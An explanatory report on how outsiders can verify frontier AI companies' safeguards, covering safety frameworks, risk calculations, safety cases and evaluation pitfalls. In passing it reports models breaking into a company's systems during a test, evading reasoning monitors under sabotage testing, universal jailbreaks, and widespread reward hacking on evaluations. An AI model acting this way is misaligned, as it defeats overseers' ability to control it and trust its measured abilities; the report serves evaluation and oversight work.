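# Outside Verification of Frontier AI Safeguards and the Role of Governments in Release Decisions

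## What is being checked when a frontier model is released?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The companies that build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, accept that some of these models could help a person make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. The companies therefore publish policies, called safety frameworks, that state which protections, or safeguards, they will apply to a model that reaches a given level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, checking who holds an account, and monitoring use.

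The company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the safeguards suffice. A claim that a model is safe to release therefore rests on judgements by people whose employer profits from the release. Outside verification is an attempt to have people outside the company check each of these judgements.

The arrangement dates from 2023. That July, seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, gave the White House voluntary commitments to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and with one another. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy the same year, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.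 They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outside actors such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing a model's risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company could therefore answer that nobody outside took part. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with a published policy.

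### From the first test to the release

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is unusually well documented in public, and other companies' releases follow much the same sequence.

The developer starts by testing for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that ask for working attacks on known software flaws. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser, and it built a chain of attacks that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened an HTML file.

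The developer then compares the model's capabilities with a threshold. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, and a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways. It can, with no human help, discover zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) and turn them into working attacks of every severity on "many hardened real-world critical systems". Or it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. No benchmark score corresponds to "many hardened" systems, so the comparison requires judgement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls, and by September 1 it had concluded that Astra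 met the threshold. It was sensible to act before the company was certain, because safeguards take time to build.

The safeguards had to cover both misuse by attackers and damage the model might do without being asked. The second had already happened during a cybersecurity test, when another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To counter misuse, OpenAI combined refusal training with classifiers (smaller models that flag dangerous exchanges), set stricter refusals for accounts it considered risky, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own collection of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To counter unauthorised actions, OpenAI added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop a task.

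Somebody then has to decide whether this is enough. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company announced on September 1 that Astra's met it. The 91.5% figure could not have settled this, because it leaves 8.5% of the test requests for other layers to catch, and the harm from requests that get past every layer has to be estimated separately. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" in its own assessments.

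OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and has monitored its use since, checking for misalignment in all external use in which the model works with tools. The company disclosed a weakness in this monitoring on the day of the release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to attempt sabotage.

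### What the three frameworks commit the companies to

The thresholds are easiest to compare in biology. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since July 8, sets two. The lower one covers AI systems "with the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches the higher one when it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Anthropic explains that this means a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model to do from start to finish what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1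 and Mythos 5.1 placed the model past the lower threshold (CB-1) but short of the higher (CB-2), a judgement the company made "with some uncertainty".

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High threshold for biology that resembles Anthropic's lower one. A model reaches it by giving "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices with a basic technical background, enabling them to create known threats. OpenAI measures that assistance against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic similarly measures its higher threshold against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the baseline in the past matters because otherwise each new model would look harmless beside the last one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

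Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its framework set the first one for biological and similar weapons at a model that gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm at severe scale. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, added another class, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains in April. The three companies' thresholds depend on the words "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", and each company decides for itself what they mean.

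Anthropic commits to less on outside review than it does on thresholds. It says it will "work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review" of its Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models every three to six months. Review is compulsory when a report covers a "highly capable" model, a term that refers to the automation of AI research, and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic must also arrange a review, public or private, whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside the board, asks for one. A model could therefore cross both biological thresholds without any duty of outside review, unless the Trust asked for it. The duty also does not delay a release, because the reports do not follow the release calendar and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling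 Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on deployment.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus of November 10 in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The company based this on what it expected of future models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Whether compulsory review now applies is debatable, because the policy's definition refers to a model that crosses the threshold, while the prospectus relies on a trend.

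Anthropic does more than its policy requires. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that METR, the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's testing body) and a group called Frontier Design all tested the model underlying Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before their release in November. But a company can drop a practice like this more easily than a written commitment. OpenAI's framework provides for outside tests of capabilities and safeguards when the company judges that a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that Google's framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

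Governments have a small role in the company statements described here, none of which makes a release wait for a government's response. Anthropic's rules on Risk Reports, external review and governance do not require it to inform a government before a release, although the company plans to share likely routes to novel weapons, and ideas for detecting them, with policymakers. OpenAI announced in August that it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test Astra, but that decision covered only one model. In the 2025 version of its framework, Google aimed to share information with the authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

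### Five kinds of checking

People use "evaluation", "audit" and "assurance" loosely, and a company can benefit from the confusion. Anthropic's 5.2 model, which is sold in two forms, can help separate the terms. Mythos 5.2 goes to vetted organisations, while Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has a filter that blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. In early testing, this filter blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than the one on Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. That could be true if the old filter blocked many harmless requests, but a weaker filter would explain the drop equally well.

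An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. A tester might send Fable a few thousand dangerous biology requests, some plain and some disguised, and count the useful answers. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. To verify that a new version is "as robust as Fable 5.1", a tester would have to run the same attacks on both versions, in the form that customers use. An audit is a structured outside review that verifies claims and also judges systems and practices against a standard. An auditor would examine who can exempt a customer from the filter, how staff approve changes to it, and what they did the last time it failed.

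Monitoring means that Anthropic itself continuously checks live traffic for people trying to get around the filter. It can reveal attacks that no tester thought of. Independent assurance is a conclusion reached against stated criteria by a reviewer the developer does not control. Others, such as an insurer or a health ministry, could act on it without repeating the work. One proposal, AI Assurance Levels, would grade how much confidence such a conclusion deserves. Even an excellent evaluation by the developer is not independent assurance if the developer alone chose the test and decided what to publish.

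### Three questions for an outsider

Whether a model is safe to release is too broad a question for any reviewer to answer directly. It includes three narrower questions: whether the model has crossed the threshold, whether the promised safeguards are in place, and whether those safeguards are strong enough. A good answer to one may not answer the others.

The first check is whether the model has crossed the threshold, because the stricter safeguards are considered only if it has. Informed people disagree about this even when they see the same material. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on extensive non-public data and agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In biology, Anthropic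 had expert teams work on demanding scenarios with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that this fell short of CB-2 and asked what higher number would have reached it. Until Anthropic answers, outsiders can't check the verdict even if they repeat the exercise exactly. The tests can also be inadequate. Anthropic's public record of changes to the policy (2026) includes a 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance.

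Checking whether the promised safeguards are in place is closer to ordinary compliance work. For the lower biological threshold, Anthropic lists classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, access controls for trusted users, attempts by hired testers to break the system, rewards for people who report flaws, and security controls. A reviewer with access to the company's systems could establish whether each exists and covers the traffic it should. Anthropic already commissions a third party, roughly once a year, to assess whether it has followed the policy's main procedural commitments, but that review does not assess substantive outcomes. A reviewer would also have to determine which commitment applies. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what its rivals did. Version 3.0 separated the company's own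 plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

Those recommendations include the test of how strong the safeguards are. For the same biological threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, with protections that are hard to get around reliably and for long. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt. Even if a reviewer found every listed safeguard switched on and working as described, whether the standard was met would still depend on how skilled the attackers are, how long they keep trying and what a single success would let them do. Developers can set out their reasoning on these points in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which gives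 a reviewer specific claims to challenge. Confirming OpenAI's 91.5% figure would establish how Astra handled the jailbreaks OpenAI had collected, but not how it would handle new ones.

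## What would show that safeguards are strong enough for a capability threshold?

An outsider can check whether safeguards are "strong enough" only if the developer has said who the attackers are, what harm they could do with the model's help, and how much of that harm it will accept. Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% does not provide any of this information. If refusal were the only barrier and an attacker tried ten jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, there would be a 59% chance that at least one worked. How alarming that is depends on how many people would try and what they could do with the answers.

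A complete claim might be that, with these safeguards in place, people with basic scientific training and less than $30,000 will use this model to cause, on average, no more than 0.05 additional mass-casualty attacks a year. A reviewer can dispute every part of this claim. The training and budget define the attacker, so the claim does not cover the well-funded expert teams in Anthropic's higher biological threshold. The word "additional" limits the claim to attacks that would have failed without the model. The 0.05 figure, or one attack in twenty years, is the residual risk the developer is willing to accept.

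### The UK procedure

The AI Security Institute, a British testing body, published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* in February 2025. It gives developers five steps for building a claim that their safeguards are strong enough. The institute's companion post, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, summarises the steps.

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve. A rule for users, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The developer also names the attackers it has in mind and the assumptions it is making.
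2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use. Some stop a person who has access to the model from getting harmful answers, some deny that person access altogether, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time. Protection against theft of the model falls outside the procedure.
3. It gathers evidence that the safeguards work, for example from red-teaming (attempts by testers to break them) or from automated attacks. Third parties should either collect this evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
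4. It plans regular reassessments, because people keep discovering new jailbreaks.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and ideally shows its reasoning to outsiders for criticism.

The last step calls for a decision but does not specify what result would be good enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* examines which measure of safeguards a developer should use and what value of it corresponds to a given level of risk.

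### An example with invented figures

The simplest way to get from a test result to a level of risk is to multiply three quantities:

**expected incidents a year = serious attempts a year × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the model's help turns failure into success**

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 1,000 serious attempts a year, 2% of them get past the safeguards, and 1% of those cause an incident that would not have happened without the model's help. The expected number of such incidents is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. If the tolerance is 0.05 incidents a year, that is four times too many. A developer that can change only the safeguards would have to cut the share of attempts that get past them from 2% to 0.5%.

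The required strength moves with the other inputs:

| Invented inputs | Expected incidents a year | Highest evasion rate that meets a tolerance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attempts, 2% evasion, 1% decisive help | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 attempts instead of 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.17% |
| 300 attempts instead of 1,000 | 0.06 | 1.7% |
| Decisive help in 3% of cases instead of 1% | 0.6 | 0.17% |
| Decisive help in 0.1% of cases instead of 1% | 0.02 | 5% |
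| A jailbreak that gets everyone past the safeguards | 10 | 0.5% |

The evidence for these inputs is uneven. Testers can measure how often attackers get past the safeguards, although it takes about 600 independent attempts with no successes to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.5%. Trials that compare people working with and without the model can measure how much it helps them. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit grades AI companies on safety, found no such trial for any of the flagship models it covered. The number of serious attempts is even harder to measure because people who plan a biological attack hide it, so experts have to guess.

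These uncertainties compound. Suppose each input has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of its central value, and the errors are independent and lognormal (a common assumption for quantities that are multiplied together). The result then has a 90% range of roughly 0.03 to 1.3 incidents a year. Its average is 0.39, almost double the central figure, because tripling an input adds more incidents than dividing it by three removes. Cutting the central estimate of evasion to 0.5% would still leave an even chance that the true risk was above the tolerance. To be 95% confident of staying below it, the developer would need a central estimate of about 0.075%.

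Multiplying averages can also hide how much of the risk comes from skilled attackers. Suppose that amateurs make 900 of the 1,000 attempts, with a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards and a 0.5% chance that the help is decisive. Skilled people make the other 100, with chances of 11% and 5.5%. The averages are still 2% and 1%, which multiply out to 0.2 expected incidents, but the actual expected number is 0.65. A developer should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of attacker.

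### Measuring safeguards by the time they cost

The three-factor formula assumes that an attacker either gets past the safeguards or fails, but an attacker who fails can try again. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures safeguards by how long they take to evade. It presents a full safety case for a hypothetical developer whose model would give dangerous help if it had no safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this kind of safety case a control safety case. The alternative is an inability safety case, in which the developer argues that the model is too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards.

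The attackers in the example have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they spend more than two weeks on an attempt. Experts in the threat write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's). The results give a curve for each tester that relates the time spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled. Banning testers' accounts would disrupt the exercise, so the developer lets them continue and adds the delay that a ban would have caused. A separate team measures that delay by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

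The developer feeds the combined curve into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which calculates risk as

**risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how much time *t* attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after that much time. The developer calculates this risk for a world without the model and for one with the safeguarded model. The difference is the risk that the release adds.

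Safeguards enter the calculation by stretching the time. Suppose a novice needs *r* answers, can use *Q* of them a day, and loses *E(r)* days to evading the safeguards. Then

**p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without safeguards**

Again using invented figures, a novice who gets 10 answers a day from an unprotected model might have a 4% chance of success after 300 answers, or 30 days. If jailbreaks and replacement accounts add 60 days, the novice doesn't reach the same 4% until day 90. The more people give up before then, the more the safeguards reduce the risk.

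Testing continues after release. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To see whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing, a method that gets the model to answer any request. In the three-factor formula, the expected rate jumps immediately from 0.2 to 10 incidents a year, but in the simulation the risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers needed time to use the answers.

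Those three months depend on example settings, and Clymer and colleagues accept that a month would be too long if an attacker could do large-scale harm within days. They leave such cases to future work, which is a serious gap for cybersecurity, where an attacker could use a working exploit as soon as the model had written it.

The main claim of the finished safety case is that the model does not raise the risk above the limit. Three claims support it. The first is that the model could raise the risk that much only by helping novices along a single identified route. The second is that risk along this route stays below the limit while the safeguards and the one-month rule are in force. The third is that the safeguards will stay in force. Each of these claims is broken down into narrower ones until they can be supported directly by evidence, such as the testers' qualifications or the fact that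 they own no shares in the company.

The evidence is weakest for the numbers. Clymer and colleagues offer only "expert assessment" for the claims that the test requests are representative and that the uplift model's simplifying assumptions and estimated inputs are cautious. They call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, but they still think an uncertain model is generally better than none. This seems right for a reviewer, because the model at least shows which guesses the conclusion depends on. Making every guess cautious would not solve the problem, because a developer that always assumes the worst will raise alarms about AI models that are safe.

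### How much company frameworks give a reviewer to check

The companies' own policies would be little help to a reviewer running such a calculation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall is not due to technical limits.

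The scores were lowest on the criteria that matter most for safeguards. No company got more than 10% for setting a measurable target for its protections against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Scores were higher for targets described in words, with 75% for OpenAI and 50% for Anthropic. But no company got more than 25% for showing that its safeguards met the target, and only OpenAI and G42, an Emirati company, reached 25% for having third parties verify this.

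The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence up to June 2026, and reported that thresholds were still "rarely quantitative". Both assessments covered five companies with published frameworks:

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
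| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The similar rankings are weaker confirmation than they look, because the Future of Life Institute took its categories from SaferAI, the organisation where Stelling and colleagues did their scoring. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third of the twelve with 24%. The scores are based on what a company has written down, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well on thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model in time. They graded Anthropic's policy before Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026.

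Companies can reasonably defend stating thresholds in words. Microsoft's framework, which METR quotes, says this allows flexibility while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. A number can also be precise but irrelevant, like a refusal rate on old jailbreaks. But a company can make its wording easier to check without using a number. METR's template for a safety framework describes an unacceptable cyber risk as a model that can, by itself, carry out attacks of the sophistication and scale typical of states, for no more than it costs to hire human specialists, and a reviewer could at least compare those costs.

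### Who sets the tolerance

The acceptable level of risk is harder to defend than the wording, because each company chooses its own. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document from its main policy, starts at more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. These figures cover only severity. Stelling and colleagues found no framework that combined severity with probability to state a tolerance, so a reviewer could not derive 0.05 incidents a year, or any other limit, from the companies' frameworks. Separate tolerances also add up. If five companies each allowed themselves 0.05 incidents a year, the public would face an average of one every four years.

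A company can also change its own standard for safeguards. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic justified its 2026 rewrite of the policy mainly as a response to a collective action problem, since the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their commitments to pause.

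The three-factor formula gives Anthropic's argument some support. If a rival already offers the same help without safeguards, another company's model will turn few additional failures into successes, so its release will pass the calculation even with weak protections. This is a correct estimate of what that one release adds. But every company can reason the same way about the others, and then none of them has to have strong safeguards.

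Clymer and colleagues suggest setting the limit so that safeguards must bring the risk down to about that of an unprotected model at a lower level of capability. This gives a reviewer something to compare, although it carries over whatever risk the company accepted from the weaker model. MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic AI risk, goes further in *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, recommending that thresholds include specific quantities and that third parties review them. A legislature could also set the limit itself.

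### Arguing towards a wanted conclusion

Even with an agreed tolerance, a developer that wants to release a model can choose estimates that meet it. In the invented example, estimating 250 serious attempts a year instead of 1,000 lowers the result to exactly 0.05 without any change to the safeguards, and nobody could easily prove the estimate wrong.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worries about a less deliberate form of this. He argues that writing a safety case puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. A reader of the Redwood Research blog doubted that the framing mattered much, because calling the document a risk report would do little to make its writers say more about extreme dangers. That may be true, but the writers would have the same employer and the same interest in a release whatever the document was called.

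*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed only part of the safety case method. In the industries that developed it, beginning with British nuclear power in 1965, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until the system is taken out of service. AI researchers tend to begin with a finished model and argue for its release. An aircraft engine is safe because of the choices its engineers made, and its test results are only part of the argument that it is safe. A case that starts after all the important decisions have been made can become "paper safety", an exercise in approving what the company has already done.

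This criticism only partly fits the misuse case that Clymer and colleagues describe. Their case begins with a finished model, but the developer keeps testing after release and must act on bad results. Feakins and colleagues answer Greenblatt by proposing that developers collect evidence about risks throughout development. Developers could then respond to a worrying result by changing the training itself, for instance to limit what the model can do with biological weapons.

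Another remedy is to have a second group argue that the model is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that reviewers read such a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason to test the idea before relying on it, but someone still needs to argue the other side when the people making the safety case work for the company that wants to release the model.

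As an easier precaution, before anyone sees the red-team results, the developer could publish its tolerance and its estimates of how many attempts there will be and how much the model would help. It could still revise these figures later, but it would have to explain any change, such as lowering the estimated number of attempts from 1,000 to 250.

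## How can an outsider test the safeguards, and what can mislead the test?

Outside testers can measure how often attackers get past the safeguards better than they can measure the other estimates in that calculation. Even a careful test can produce a wrong figure, or a correct figure for a different question. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, May 2026) gives advice on avoiding both problems. OpenAI has a stake in this advice because outsiders will apply it to OpenAI's own models, but most of it would make their tests more demanding.

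### Planning the test

A tester has to begin with the claim, because a set-up that suits one claim can be useless for another. The playbook distinguishes three kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example | Suitable set-up | Risk with the wrong set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can carry out an attack that would take an expert 20 hours | The best tools and largest budget a capable user would plausibly have | The model looks weaker than it is |
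| Safeguard | Attackers with a given skill and budget cannot get this help | The strongest attack those attackers could plausibly make | The result covers only simpler attacks |
| Comparison | The new version is as robust as the old one | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both | The difference comes from the set-up |

The claim also limits what others can cite the result for. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so the evaluation doesn't prove that Anthropic applied its policy correctly.

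Next, the tester fixes the configuration, which includes the exact version of the model, its settings and tools, and every safeguard around it. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports that expert red-teamers who kept trying could make the model itself fail on dangerous biology requests. But a classifier caught the most serious jailbreaks, and the configuration OpenAI launched blocked every high-severity one that the testers had found and verified. Testing the model alone would have made the product look unsafe, even though the whole product stopped those particular attacks. If the company later loosens the classifier, the result for the whole product no longer applies.

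To test a capability claim, the tester needs the opposite configuration, because refusals would hide what the model can do. OpenAI therefore gave versions of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer cyber requests to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. An outsider who wants to check both the threshold and the safeguards needs two versions, one with the protections reduced and one exactly as customers will get it.

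The tester then defines the adversary and the budget. For an attacker with basic scientific training and $30,000, the budget covers working hours, replacement accounts, computing and the number of attempts. Hiring amateurs for an afternoon would make the safeguards look stronger than they are, while a team of specialists with unlimited time could make them look weaker, an error the playbook also warns about. Choosing the adversary is difficult because amateurs can use whatever specialists publish. To test a claim about expert misuse, testers need to prepare as experts would. Using software it had built for the purpose, AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that a test with simpler prompts could have missed. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

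The last choice before the test starts is the harness, meaning the tools, prompts, memory and control software through which a model acts. In a long task, a model can lose track of what it has already tried. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which condenses earlier work to keep the important parts available. A tester whose harness lacked this feature would have measured the harness's limits along with the model's. OpenAI now asks capability testers to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, because customers are likely to use the model that way.

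### How a weak capability test leads to weak safeguards

Stricter safeguards apply only above a capability threshold, so if a test misses a model's dangerous ability, the model is released with protections meant for a weaker one. A later test might correctly find that those protections work as described, even though the model needs stricter ones.

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 could help with known biological weapons but not with novel ones, partly because it still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. Anthropic therefore released it with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. If a better harness or more working time would have removed those weaknesses, Anthropic chose safeguards for the wrong level.

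A genuine success proves that a model can do something, but a failure shows only that it did not do so under the test's conditions. The most important condition is often the budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The playbook cites an AISI test on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Because 59% was the largest gain AISI saw, it is not a suitable correction for other scores.

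AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, defined as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones, a cyber range that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete the range.

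Long tasks need the most tokens, so a token cap cuts off the hardest ones first. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. A cap that barely affected last year's results can therefore seriously understate the abilities of a model that is close to a threshold. A larger budget does not always help. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are greatest where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds.

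A low cap is still useful for comparisons. AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness for its time horizons because, without the limit, recent models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The resulting figures are comparable between models, but a developer should not use them to show that a model is below a threshold. The playbook says to report a result as a lower bound if performance is still rising when the test ends.

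A tester can also miss an ability by making too few attempts. GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's ranges, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, there was a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten attempts would fail and the model would appear unable to do the task. A 10% success rate may still be enough for an attacker. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, so an attacker with the same odds would need at most a billion tokens per success on average. Whether that is a barrier depends on the price of tokens, so the playbook recommends reporting the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate.

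### Successes and failures that mislead

Once the runs are finished, the tester has to find out what happened in them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work involved. Staff first try the model on a small set of development tasks, choose a harness and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. They then run each task in a larger test set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Software flags suspicious runs, people look for others, and several reviewers check the flagged runs before METR calculates a time horizon. This process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR's main measure uses a 50% chance of success, so it isn't directly comparable with AISI's 80% figures.

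The reviewers mainly look for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. According to the playbook, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks about 13 hours long, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR excluded successes that came from reward hacking. Without the review, readers would have believed that the model could handle tasks twice as long.

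The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. It cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same harness, and METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
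| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR rightly considered none of these figures robust. A model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do, and discarding it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR still concluded, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but it is weaker as outside verification because part of the evidence came from OpenAI, whose claim METR was checking.

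Cheating occurs across companies and kinds of test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in an AISI study tried to get around the rules of cyber tasks, GPT-5.4 in about 14% of cases. In cybersecurity, separating cheating from ability is partly artificial, because a real attacker would gladly use an unintended way in. Testers should at least report these runs separately, since they may reveal a dangerous skill that the task wasn't designed to measure.

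Reading a few transcripts is not enough to catch cheating. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of CAISI, describes software that uses a language model to search through test logs. CAISI found several cases of cheating in its own past tests. In some, the model had come across the solution, and in others it had exploited the grading. People then checked each successful case.

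A test is contaminated if the model finds the solution during the test or has already seen it in training. Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so OpenAI built a new set of browser flaws for Astra. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that hides its test data from models for the same reason, starting with models that handle both images and text.

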